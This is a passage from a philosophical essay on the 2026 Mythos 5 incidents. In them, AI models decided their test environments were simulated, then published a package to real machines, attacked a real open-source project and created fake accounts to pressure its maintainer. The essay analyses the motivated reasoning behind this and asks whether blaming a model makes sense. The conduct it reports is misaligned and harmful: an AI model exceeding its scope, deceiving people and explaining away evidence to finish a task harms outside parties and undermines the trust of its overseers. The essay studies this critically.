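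When the model admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was going ahead. In 56 percent of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and said its surroundings were certainly simulated. In 7 percent, it stopped or limited its actions. In one exchange, it put the probability that its target was real at 5 percent, then lowered it to 1 or 2 percent when asked to justify proceeding. The request gave it no evidence of a simulation and, if anything, an operator's concern suggests that something real is at stake.

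None of this shows that Mythos 5 deliberately deceived anyone, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware that its reasoning was misleading. Anthropic also translated the model's activations into ordinary language, using a tool that can make things up. In 19 percent of the 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated in its reasoning, the translation described something real. Anthropic treats this result as inconclusive by itself.

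### What changed the model's answers and what changed its actions

Anthropic also edited the transcript and let Mythos 5 continue from there. When Anthropic added signs of a real system, such as certificate details, just before the point where the model committed to the plan, the share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. The share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 percent. When asked about real-world effects at the end of such reruns, the model acknowledged them in 17 percent of its answers, compared with 10 percent without the added signs and 3 percent with added signs of a simulation. These last three figures are very uncertain.

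A single unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica had a much greater effect. When Anthropic inserted it, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Mythos 5 acted much the same when Anthropic added signs of a simulation, but differently when it learned unambiguously that there was no simulation. By Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, it therefore believed its written claim that the target was simulated, though it could have held that belief for bad reasons.

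The result with weaker evidence suggests a practical fault as well. A model that says its target might be real may still think this unlikely, so it can go ahead without disbelieving what it said. But even a small chance of harming strangers can be a good reason to stop. Anthropic calls this fault recklessness, and correcting the model's belief would not necessarily remove it. Opus 4.7 correctly believed its target was real and attacked anyway. It interacted with the target in about two thirds of reruns, with or without an added record showing a long-established business, but in 23 percent when a banner forbade access.

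### The UK AISI incident

Mythos 5 was also involved in a separate incident in July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). This time the internet connection was deliberate. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. It referred to the people involved as "personas". Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that AISI said in August it could not yet be certain how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

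AISI's researchers returned to that question in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026). They examined when the model described the maintainer as simulated, how this related to its decision to attack, and whether it was a reasonable inference from the information the model had.

The researchers edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 would have read just before a key step. They replaced misleading words like "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise and that an attack would harm real people. They then either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it about the maintainer. Once the summary included about four clarifications, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack in every rerun,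 even with all 16. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 reruns.

By Ward and colleagues' test, this case differs from that of the published package. The model acted the same way whether or not its summary said the maintainer was real, so a belief that the maintainer was simulated doesn't explain the attack well. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have influenced the model's answers to direct questions more than its conduct in long, difficult tasks. They found similar gaps between answers and actions in several other models. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether anyone would be harmed, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of Anthropic's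 own reruns of the incident, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models.

To assess the models' reasoning, Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of justification that they considered clearly invalid and counted how often they appeared when models said whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model tested. In 34 percent of its answers, it argued that an exercise must have a reliable solution, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This is circular because it assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution. In 21 percent, it cited the project's resemblance to the theme of the exercise, but it had found the project by searching for that theme, so any project it found, real or planted, would have matched.

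Every invalid justification the researchers observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A model that merely reasoned poorly should sometimes make mistakes in the other direction. Less capable models from the same company also made fewer such mistakes, so lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. The researchers think the model favoured conclusions that would make it acceptable to finish the task.

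### The date and the file

Two of these justifications rely on clues that can seem much stronger than they are. Both can be checked with likelihood ratios, which here compare how probable a clue is if the target is staged with how probable it is if the target is real.

In both incidents, Mythos 5 reached computers that showed the year as 2026 and treated this as proof that someone had staged the environment. The model presumably expected an earlier year because its training data ended before then. Suppose it assigned a 2 percent chance to a real computer showing 2026 and a 50 percent chance to a staged one showing it. The likelihood ratio would be 0.5 / 0.02, or 25, which would raise even odds of staging to 25 to 1.

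The calculation is valid, but the 2 percent is wrong. Developers always use a model after collecting its training data, and often keep using it for a year or more. Mythos 5 was released in June 2026. If the model had allowed for this, it might have given a real computer a 95 percent chance of showing 2026. Staged computers usually take the date from the machine they run on, so their chance might be 90 percent. The ratio is then about 0.95, and the date is almost no evidence either way. The model had little independent information about the year and could have learned it from the computers. Instead, it treated its guess about the year as certain and concluded that the computers were fake.

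The other inference concerns CLAUDE.md, a file in the maintainer's project that gives Claude instructions when it works as a programming assistant. In 90 percent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the file as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent or an invented person. Järviniemi and colleagues call this inference invalid because a human who uses Claude would have the file too.

Such a file is probably not enough to conclude that a project is staged, because invented maintainers are rare. Suppose evaluators who invent a maintainer nearly always include such a file, and only a tenth of real projects have one. The likelihood ratio is then about 10, so the file is evidence of staging. But if the model's search could have led it to any of 1,000 projects, one of which evaluators had planted, the file would be in the planted project and in about 100 of the 999 real ones. Finding it would therefore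 raise the credence that this project is the planted one from 0.001 to only about 0.01.

The model also supported its conclusion with the maintainer's public profile, which mentioned AI tools, and with how quickly the maintainer approved their own changes. One would expect all of this if the maintainer simply programmed with an AI assistant. Once the file has made that likely, the other observations add little.

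### The instructions as testimony

If the models' belief was reasonable, it was mostly because of what Anthropic told them. Testimony is evidence when the speaker is in a position to know and has no apparent reason to mislead. The people who set up an exercise usually know whether it has internet access. Anthropic was mistaken, but it believed what it told the models.

Evidence that a statement is false, or that the speaker is unreliable on the point, can defeat the justification for believing the statement. Mythos 5 had some evidence of both kinds when it found that its machine could reach what looked like the internet. Either the statement about internet access was false, or the apparent internet was part of the simulation. By choosing the second explanation, the model could keep trusting everything it had been told, which was sensible after one or two surprising outputs.

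The replica hypothesis has some basis in existing tests. Järviniemi and colleagues ran experiments in environments where a language model wrote the replies of every outside service. In one of them, Mythos 5 reasoned that a certificate was genuine, so it must be on the real GitHub, the site where programmers share code, but the certificate was part of the simulation. In 89 percent of its runs in these environments, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tools' outputs were fabricated. A model that knows about such tests has reason not to treat any single output as conclusive.

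A simulated internet has to remain convincing for as long as the run lasts. If each reply independently had a one-in-200 chance of containing a noticeable slip, the chance of 1,000 replies without one would be under 1 percent. Long consistency is therefore evidence that the internet is real. In the AISI incident, when independent sources agreed about the date, Mythos 5 sometimes treated this as a sign of a good simulation instead. The research model found what looked like slips, including a missing public file store and some implausibly fast replies, so its evidence was more mixed.

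No single action marks the point at which the instructions stopped supporting Mythos 5's belief, but it is reasonable to place it no later than action 81. At that action, the model wrote that the registry's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet", and it had already contacted several outside services. It dismissed the thought one action later. Its evidence by then required it to suspend judgement, though not to conclude that the internet was real. The evidence for a real internet was much stronger more than 1,000 actions later, after strangers' computers had installed its package.

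Mythos 5 had less excuse to rely on testimony in the AISI incident. The system prompt that Järviniemi and colleagues reproduce describes a competition and allows the model to install extra software, but it contains no statement that the internet is simulated or out of reach. The description of the maintainer as a "persona" came from the model's own summaries, which are a kind of testimony from its earlier self. As with Goldman's forgotten article about broccoli, a belief preserved this way is justified only if it was well formed to begin with. Writing a poorly supported conclusion into a summary doesn't improve its support, but the model that later reads the summary may be unable to see how weak the support was.

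### How far the investigations can be trusted

Both investigations rely heavily on what the models wrote, and a model's written reasoning may not show why it acted. Anthropic found that slightly rewording a question could change the answer. Language models also did much of the classification, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than absolute figures such as the 79 percent.

Another weakness of the reruns is that they partly measure the model's tendency to continue what it has started, because they begin partway through a transcript in which it has already misbehaved. Anthropic tested how much this matters by reminding Mythos 5 which systems were in scope. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder came last, but only 40 percent when three of its own turns came after it.

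In a simulated copy of an incident, unlike in the original, a model is right to say that its surroundings are simulated. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. In every run with such actions, the model had said that its surroundings, or at least the people in them, were fake. Anthropic can't tell how many of those conclusions were biased and how many were correct responses to an unconvincing imitation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident for this reason.

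Anthropic and AISI both have a stake in how the incidents are judged. Anthropic built the models, and The Record reports that AISI acknowledged its own design choices had partly enabled its incident. Both have arranged for an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's agreement initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR access to transcripts and employees. The review was still to come when AISI published its study. METR has published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it is based only on Anthropic's August risk report, so it is not an independent check of the incidents.

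### Early and late in the run

Soon after Mythos 5 reached the internet, it had seen only a few surprising outputs. An evidentialist can say that, at that point, its instructions and its knowledge of realistic exercises justified a high credence that everything was simulated. On Martin Smith's view, they may even have justified outright belief, because the failure of a supposedly sealed network would call for an explanation. The model was therefore in a better position than one with only a base rate to go on.

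It is less clear whether the model believed this for a good reason. When it dismissed its doubts at action 82, it relied on the date and on certificate authorities it didn't recognise, which were both poor grounds. If its belief was based on them, the model had propositional justification, because of the instructions, but lacked doxastic justification. If its belief was based on the instructions and the other reasons played no part, it may have had both. One could test this by removing the statement about internet access from the instructions and running the model again, but none of the reruns that Anthropic describes does this.

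Late in the run, the evidence no longer supported the model's belief that it was in a simulation. Copies of the model recognised most of the outputs as signs of a real system, so it was unlike the logic student who can't see what follows from a sentence. It had propositional justification for serious doubt but didn't use it. For an evidentialist, the belief therefore went from justified, or at least justifiable, to unjustified, even though it was false all along.

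A reliabilist will ask how the model reached its conclusion. Trusting evaluators' descriptions of their own exercises is probably a reliable process, so a belief formed this way may have been justified early on. Training may also have encouraged the conclusion directly. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulated, and suggests that models may therefore lean towards "simulated" whenever they are unsure. The maintenance model that learned from staged tasks would have the same habit, which leads to correct conclusions in training but not outside it. The error also occurs in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that models showed awareness of a simulation in 0.76 percent of its internal deployment traffic.

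Later, the process looks more like interpreting each new fact in whatever way lets the task continue. That is unreliable on almost any subject, so even a reliabilist who counts training runs has little reason to approve of it. The belief also fails Goldman's condition about available processes. The isolated copies show roughly what the model would have concluded about each output if it had considered it separately, and anyone who added up those conclusions would have given up the belief. The research model's process did badly even while the model was investigating with some care, since it concluded that it was in a simulation in 75 percent of Anthropic's reruns of that stage.

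On the knowledge-first view, Mythos 5's belief that the internet was simulated was never justified, because it was false. The model may have had an excuse at first, since someone disposed to believe only what they know might well have trusted the evaluators, just as Mary trusted her eyes in the museum. By action 82 such a person would have dropped the belief, so Mythos 5 no longer met the conduct norm and had no excuse. On Heil's stricter version, there is no excuse, even early in the run, for a belief reached by reasoning towards a convenient conclusion. Lacking an excuse doesn't settle whether anyone may blame the model.

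The research model's final belief, that it had broken into a real company's system, does better on all three accounts. The belief was true, and the model's evidence supported it. It also seems to have been based on that evidence, because the model never stopped its attack when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictional one. The model rarely stopped in the reruns, but that doesn't by itself prevent the belief from being knowledge. The model was lucky to notice the name's significance, but someone who happens to look up at the right moment can still know what they see.

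## Whether blame is an apt response

Suppose an employee picks the wrong server and asks the maintenance model to delete records that customers still need. The model concludes that it is being tested and deletes them. An engineer could call this conclusion false, unjustified or biased without blaming the model. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone ever deserves blame for a belief.

### Justified belief as blameless belief

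Some philosophers connect justification and blame by definition. On the deontological conception, a belief is justified if the believer breaks no duty in holding it. These duties serve the aim of believing truths and avoiding falsehoods. Lecture notes from UC Davis compare this idea with ethical theories based on obligation. If the conception is right, a believer deserves no blame for a justified belief.

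In 1988 William Alston raised two objections to the deontological conception of justification. The first is that we have duties only where we have a choice, and we don't seem to choose our beliefs. Someone who walks into a brightly lit room can't help believing that the lights are on. If no belief is under voluntary control, nobody has a duty to believe or not to believe anything, and the deontological conception never applies.

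Feldman and Conee use a similar example to show that a belief can be both involuntary and clearly justified. The example supports evidentialism, which doesn't require voluntary control, but it doesn't show that blaming someone for such a belief makes sense. In *How We Choose Our Beliefs*, Salmieri and Bayer (2013) argue that we do choose our beliefs, and that Alston wrongly takes such a choice to require assent to a specific claim. Someone might instead choose, for example, to think a question through without choosing the answer in advance.

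Alston's second objection allows for indirect control. We can influence our beliefs by gathering evidence or improving our habits, so perhaps we are to blame for a belief that we would have avoided by doing our duty earlier. But someone who has done everything they could may still believe something on poor grounds. *What is epistemic blame?* (Brown, 2018) describes two people who accept the same attractive fallacy. One has learned to avoid it and can see the mistake. The other lacks that ability, and nobody has taught her better. An internalist can say that both beliefs are unjustified but only the first person is blameworthy.

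A model that learned from staged tasks to answer "test" may be blameless for the habit, but this gives its answer no better support. A believer can also be blameworthy for holding a justified belief. For example, a simple reliabilist might call a belief justified because good eyesight produced it, even if the believer ignored strong evidence that something was wrong. We therefore need an account of blame that is separate from our account of justification.

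### What blaming someone for a belief involves

Brown discusses Laurence BonJour's example of Maud, who resembles the reliable clairvoyant discussed earlier but has strong evidence against her belief that the President is in New York. The television is showing apparently live pictures of him in Washington, and she knows the scientific case against clairvoyance. She understands all this evidence and dismisses it. Her friends might get angry and ask how she can believe such a thing, but they wouldn't punish her or demand an apology.

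Brown adapts George Sher's account of moral blame to explain this reaction. Maud's friends believe that she has believed badly, meaning she has broken a norm of belief without an excuse, and they want her not to have done so. This belief and desire dispose them to feel annoyed and to rebuke her. Since they can't change what she has already believed, they try instead to get her to appreciate the evidence she ignored. They have no reason to demand compensation, because her belief about the President wronged nobody.

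Cameron Boult gives a relationship-based account of blame for beliefs, which *Trust Reductions, Epistemic Blame, and Preventative Measures* (Heil, 2025) sets out in detail. We expect one another to be reliable sources of information and to trust other reliable sources when appropriate. We blame someone for a belief when we judge that they have fallen short of these expectations and adjust our own intentions and expectations accordingly, usually by trusting them less. In Heil's example, Stephen consults a fortune-teller before buying shares, and his colleague Amari decides to stop trusting his financial advice, which counts as blaming him on Boult's account.

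Antti Kauppinen also focuses on reduced trust, but he describes it as a way of holding people accountable for breaking epistemic norms rather than as blame. On his view, an engineer who stops relying on the model's statements about whether it is being tested could be holding it accountable without feeling anger.

### Whether ordinary assessment is enough

Smartt, in *Scepticism about Epistemic Blame*, argues that there is no distinctively epistemic kind of blame. Blame has a sting that mere assessment lacks, and he thinks our responses to bad reasoning either lack this sting or get it from something else. He draws on Sinan Dogramaci's account of what assessments are for. When we call someone's belief irrational, we warn others not to rely on that person and press them to do better. If assessment already does both, epistemic blame seems to have no further purpose.

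Smartt also points out that we reduce our trust in people we don't blame. We shouldn't rely on the strange beliefs of a four-year-old, someone raised in a cult, or someone whose coffee was drugged, but all three have excuses. Reduced trust therefore can't be enough for blame.

Smartt argues against Brown with the example of the philosopher David Lewis, who admitted that he had held inconsistent beliefs about the directions of a street and a nearby railway. Smartt does not wish Lewis had believed otherwise and feels little about the mistake. He would react more strongly to a politician who reasoned badly about climate change, but that case involves more than an epistemic norm. He adds that Brown's account would also create a special "prudential blame" for a friend who never saves for retirement, which he finds implausible.

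Matheson and Milam argue that blame for non-moral failings is never justified. As Piovarchy explains in *Scepticism About Epistemic Blame Scepticism*, they hold that people are blameworthy only if they fail to meet an obligation, and that each apparent case of non-moral blame is either really moral blame or unfitting. For example, someone who blames a player for missing a goal may, when challenged, mention the player's huge salary or failure to practise. Matheson and Milam say that blame seems out of place once we remove such moral features from a case.

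Piovarchy doubts that this method can settle anything. He imagines philosophers who are convinced that blame is justified only for failings such as bad reasoning. They would demand examples of wrongdoing without bad reasoning, then report that blame seemed out of place in those cases. We wouldn't accept this as an argument against moral blame. Against Smartt, he observes that moral assessments also put pressure on people, yet nobody concludes that moral blame is useless. It also makes sense to say, "He's too irrational to rely on, but I don't blame him."

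These replies show that the sceptics haven't ruled out epistemic blame, but not that such blame explains our reaction to the maintenance model, because the model's error also destroys customers' data. Cardiff University's *Can People Be Epistemically Blameworthy?* considers the easy explanation that we seem to blame people for beliefs because beliefs often have moral consequences. Believers in a conspiracy theory about a pizzeria, for example, sent its owners death threats. If we would hardly care about the same false belief in a run where the model deleted nothing, we are probably blaming the model for the deletion.

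The dispute also affects the knowledge-first view. If there is no epistemic blame, Smartt asks, what is a deceived thinker excused from?

### The problem of excused believers

In *Epistemic blame as relationship modification*, Boult (2023) replies to the objection about excused believers by saying that Smartt mischaracterises the role of the judgement that someone has impaired an epistemic relationship. On Boult's account, an adjustment in trust counts as blame only if it goes with that judgement.

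Piovarchy, in *Epistemic Blame isn't Relationship Modification*, argues that this doesn't solve the problem. If the relationship requires people to be reliable, a child or a drugged adult impairs it too. Boult has therefore suggested that we expect people to avoid epistemic failings unless they have an excuse. But then neither someone with an excuse nor someone with a justified belief has violated the expectation, so the account no longer separates excuse from justification. It also needs an independent theory of excuses, and the idea of a relationship would then explain little.

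T. M. Scanlon's theory of moral blame, on which Boult builds, avoids this difficulty by focusing on people's attitudes towards one another. A friend who promised to help you move house and then fell into a coma has shown no lack of concern for you. Piovarchy argues that this solution doesn't work for belief, because most bad beliefs reveal only what someone thinks about the subject. He allows that motivated reasoning, in which what people care about influences what they believe, may be an exception.

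Heil concludes that reduced trust isn't a form of blame. He compares it to preventive measures in law, such as taking away the driving licence of someone whose illness makes driving unsafe. These measures don't require guilt, though a court can combine them with punishment, as when an illegal street racer is punished and also loses his licence. Similarly, we reduce trust in unreliable sources to protect other people from their errors. This is appropriate only while we have reason to expect more errors. For example, it makes sense to doubt someone's reports of barns while he drives through a district full of barn facades, and to trust him again when he leaves.

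Heil's account fits the maintenance model best. If the model keeps mistaking real runs for tests, the company can stop relying on the model's judgement without first deciding whether it has an excuse or can deserve blame.

### Four ways to go wrong

Suppose developers require a model to answer "test" or "real" when the inputs are indistinguishable, and it answers "test" in a real run. No guessing rule could have made it more reliable in real runs without making it less reliable in tests, so the wrong answer alone doesn't justify blaming the model. The model may not even believe its answer. If its credence that it was in a test was 0.9, that matched the base rate, even though the run was real. There is also little reason to trust the model less than others on this question, since nobody with the same information could do better.

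Overconfidence is a fault. Suppose the model has read the register but reports a credence of 0.999 that it is being tested. The register supports odds of 9 to 1, but a credence of 0.999 implies odds of 999 to 1, which are 111 times too high. The model is equally at fault in the 900 tests and the 100 real runs, so anyone who blames it only in the real runs is responding to the outcome rather than to the overconfidence.

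The model has an excuse if someone gave it a convincing but false register that listed 999 of every 1,000 runs as tests. If it had the right figures and could have done the calculation, it resembles the person who had learned to avoid the fallacy, and on Brown's account mild blame could be apt. But telling the model the correct odds and relying less on its estimates seems to be enough, which supports Smartt's view that assessment can replace blame.

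A model that fails to check may still have a justified belief, since neither Feldman and Conee's view nor Goldman's requires further investigation for justification. The fault is then in the model's conduct. How much it ought to check depends on what it is about to do. It should probably query the server before deleting customers' records, but it hardly needs to before answering an idle question about whether it is being tested. If every query would return the same result in a test and in real use, checking would be useless, and the model isn't to blame for skipping it.

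Biased weighing is the strongest candidate for epistemic blame because it most resembles Maud's fault. The model has evidence that its run is real and can recognise what the evidence means, but explains it away. Mythos 5 seems to have reasoned this way in both of its 2026 incidents.

Piovarchy makes an exception for motivated reasoning. If the aim of finishing a task determines whether a model treats strangers as real, its belief shows something about how it treats their interests, so his objection to Boult has less force against blame for this kind of belief. But if the belief is objectionable because it involves disregard for strangers, the blame is at least partly moral. Brown describes a similar case, in which a property developer ignores evidence that a tower block's cladding is unsafe and residents die in a fire. She considers him epistemically and morally blameworthy, and thinks he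 arguably wrongs the residents by believing as he does.

We often can't easily tell whether a particular error is of this kind. The dissertation *Epistemic blame* argues that we can rarely know whether others are epistemically blameworthy, and that such cases are probably rare enough to justify a charitable reluctance to blame. Developers can rerun a model with altered evidence, which nobody can do with a person. But the model's written reasoning may not show what caused its conclusion, so developers also have reason to be reluctant to blame it.

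### From a justified belief to a justified deletion

Suppose the model's evidence supports a credence of 0.95 that it is being tested, leaving a 5 percent chance that the records are real. Let *B* be the benefit of completing the task in a test, and let *H* be the net harm of completing it in a real run. If stopping has a value of zero, the expected value of proceeding is

0.95*B* − 0.05*H*.

This is positive only if *H* is less than 19 times *B*. More generally, if *p* is the chance that the run is real, the harm must be less than (1 − *p*) / *p* times the benefit.

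| Chance that the run is real | Greatest harm at which proceeding breaks even |
|---|---|
| 25% | 3 times the benefit |
| 10% | 9 times the benefit |
| 5% | 19 times the benefit |
| 1% | 99 times the benefit |
| 0.1% | 999 times the benefit |

Permanently deleting customers' records could easily be thousands of times worse than leaving a test unfinished. Even a credence of 0.999 that the situation is a test might then be too low to make deletion worthwhile. Small changes in the estimate can also matter a lot. When Mythos 5 lowered its estimate that the situation was real from 5 percent to 1 or 2 percent without new evidence, the harm it could accept rose from 19 times the benefit to between 49 and 99 times.

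The benefit may also be smaller than it appears. Evaluators want to learn how the model behaves in real use. A model that would stop in a real run gives them the right information by stopping in the test, and completing the task could make the test less useful.

The model may have a better option than either stopping or deleting the records at once. Suppose it can prevent the harm by making a backup first, which reduces the payoff by *c*. Deleting after a backup is then worth at least 0.95*B* − *c*, which is better than deleting without one if *c* is less than 0.05*H*. If the harm is ten times the benefit, immediate deletion has an expected value of 0.45*B*, so it is better than stopping, but making a backup first is better still if *c* is less than 0.5*B*. A backup protects the records even if the model cannot tell from its inputs whether they are real.

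Expected value may not settle whether the model is permitted to delete the records. The customers haven't agreed to risk their data for a test, so the model may have a reason not to delete the records even if doing so has positive expected value. Either way, a model could be justified in its high credence that it is being tested, or even in believing it outright, and still act wrongly by deleting the records. A model could also reach the same belief through biased reasoning and then do nothing risky. Opus 4.7 correctly believed that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, so any blame for that attack can't depend on a mistake about whether the target was real.

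Philosophers disagree about when ignorance excuses an act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* distinguishes control-based, capacitarian and quality-of-will views. Roughly, on a control-based view, the excuse depends on whether the ignorance came from something the agent could control, such as a decision to skip an easy check. On a capacitarian view, it depends on whether the agent could and should have known better, and on a quality-of-will view, it depends on whether the act shows a lack of concern for others. But a model that assigns a 5 percent chance to real harm isn't ignorant of the risk, so its belief that it is probably being tested can't excuse it for ignoring that risk.

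### Whether a language model can be a target of blame

The argument so far assumes that a model can deserve blame. Brown mentions several accounts of responsibility for belief that don't require voluntary control. Some require that it make sense to ask the believer for reasons, others that the believer be able to recognise and respond to reasons, and others that the believer have indirect control over the belief.

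The 2026 investigations give mixed evidence about whether models respond to reasons. In one incident, a clear statement that the host was real changed what Mythos 5 did, but in the other it kept attacking the open-source project even when its answers acknowledged the harm. We would normally think worse of a person who understood the harm and attacked anyway. But a model's ability to give the right answer may have little connection with what it does during a long task, so that ability is weak evidence that the model could have acted on the reasons it stated.

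Mythos 5's training may also make it less blameworthy. Like the reasoner who could see the fallacy, copies of Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system. But that reasoner had also learned to avoid the mistake, whereas Mythos 5 may have learned in simulated environments to treat uncertain surroundings as fake, so its education may have been more like the second person's. One could object that people don't choose the upbringing that gives them their vices either, and many philosophers think we may still blame them for acting on those vices. Training may weaken the case for blaming a model, but it can't remove all responsibility unless upbringing can do the same for people.

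A model can indirectly control its beliefs when it has tools to query a server or reread a log, but not when it must answer a single message. Its control over its actions also varies. In one of the 2026 incidents, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task but a software fault prevented it, so it would be unfair to blame the model just for failing to end the run.

It is also unclear who or what we would be blaming. The run that deleted the records is over, and later copies have the same weights but usually no memory of it. On Brown's account, blame can be private, so the target doesn't have to hear it. But one of the usual aims of blame is to make the target appreciate a reason it ignored, and a run that has ended can't appreciate anything. If we blame the weights instead, we also blame copies that have never deleted anything. It makes more sense to distrust all those copies,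 as Heil's account allows, because they probably share the disposition that caused the error.

Piovarchy argues that blame helps people become responsive to norms, at first through outside pressure and later because they have internalised the norms. Changing a model's future behaviour by retraining it isn't enough to count as blaming it. Brown points out that drugs or brain surgery could make someone follow norms better without anyone blaming them. Retraining seems closer to surgery than to a rebuke, since it changes the weights directly and doesn't depend on the model accepting criticism.

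Models can give reasons when asked, but those may not be the reasons that produced the belief. People also invent reasons after the fact, so this alone doesn't show that models aren't answerable for their beliefs. Being answerable isn't enough for blame, though. Brown notes that we can ask both people who accepted the fallacy for their reasons, even though they aren't equally blameworthy.

The case for blaming a model is strongest if it understood the evidence, had a safe alternative, and would have acted differently if given better reasons. Even then, blame might achieve none of its usual aims. Engineers can criticise the model's reasoning and restrict what it may do without deciding whether blame is apt.

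### The testers' standing and responsibility

A person can deserve blame from some people and not from others. Brown mentions that someone guilty of the same fault may lack standing to blame, because their blame would be hypocritical. Evaluators who make test inputs indistinguishable from real ones can't fairly complain that the model failed to detect a difference they removed. They can still object to overconfidence or to a deletion without a backup, because the model could still use the base rate and consider the possible harm.

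Testers have even less standing to blame a model when they have given it false information. Anthropic didn't verify its statement that the models in its security exercises had no internet access, so it is poorly placed to blame a model for believing the statement without checking. It has more standing to criticise what Mythos 5 did later, when the model had strong evidence against the statement and explained it away. The owners of the systems that the models attacked made neither mistake, and they have standing to blame the models even if the testers don't.

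The testers may share responsibility for the model's error. Boult (2024), in *Epistemic Complicity*, gives the example of Jim, whose ten-year-old son forgets to secure the lid of the rubbish bin, and raccoons make a mess of the neighbour's yard. The neighbour can fairly hold Jim accountable, though perhaps less than if Jim had forgotten the lid himself. Boult argues that people can likewise be responsible for contributing to someone else's epistemic failing. He bases this complicity on causal contribution and allows degrees of blame.

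Early in its run, Mythos 5 may have been justified in believing what Anthropic told it. If so, the model had not yet made an epistemic error, and Anthropic could not be complicit in one, but Anthropic was directly responsible for not verifying the connection. Later, the model reasoned badly. If its training had encouraged it to treat uncertain surroundings as simulated, Anthropic contributed to that error.

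Developers are responsible for their own decisions whether or not models can deserve blame. Even if a model is just a faulty machine, its developers can be to blame for testing it carelessly or giving it access to other people's systems.

### Reviewing an incident without blame

In aviation and software engineering, organisations often review accidents without assigning blame. They ask what made the error possible and what would prevent it next time. This encourages people to report their mistakes, because they have less reason to fear punishment. The same approach could help with models. If developers penalise a model in training whenever its output includes an admission that a target may be real, it may learn to leave such admissions out.

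In a blameless review of the deletion by the maintenance model, investigators would look beyond the model's false belief and ask why the employee could select the wrong server so easily, why the software allowed permanent deletion without a backup, and whether anyone had told the model what to do when it was unsure. Automatic backups would protect customers even if the model made the same mistake again. Similarly, if evaluators block network access at the machine, outsiders' safety doesn't depend on whether the model believes the internet is real.

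The company could also stop the model from deleting records until it had handled doubtful cases safely in further runs. By Heil's standard, this restriction would be appropriate only if the error was likely to recur, and the company should lift it once the cause was gone. If a single forged register caused the deletion, for example, securing the register would make more sense than restricting the model indefinitely.

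The company may owe its customers an apology and compensation even if such a review finds that the model's belief was justified and no employee was careless. If the review finds that a manager knew about the missing backups and ignored the risk, the customers may reasonably blame that manager, whether or not they also blame the model.
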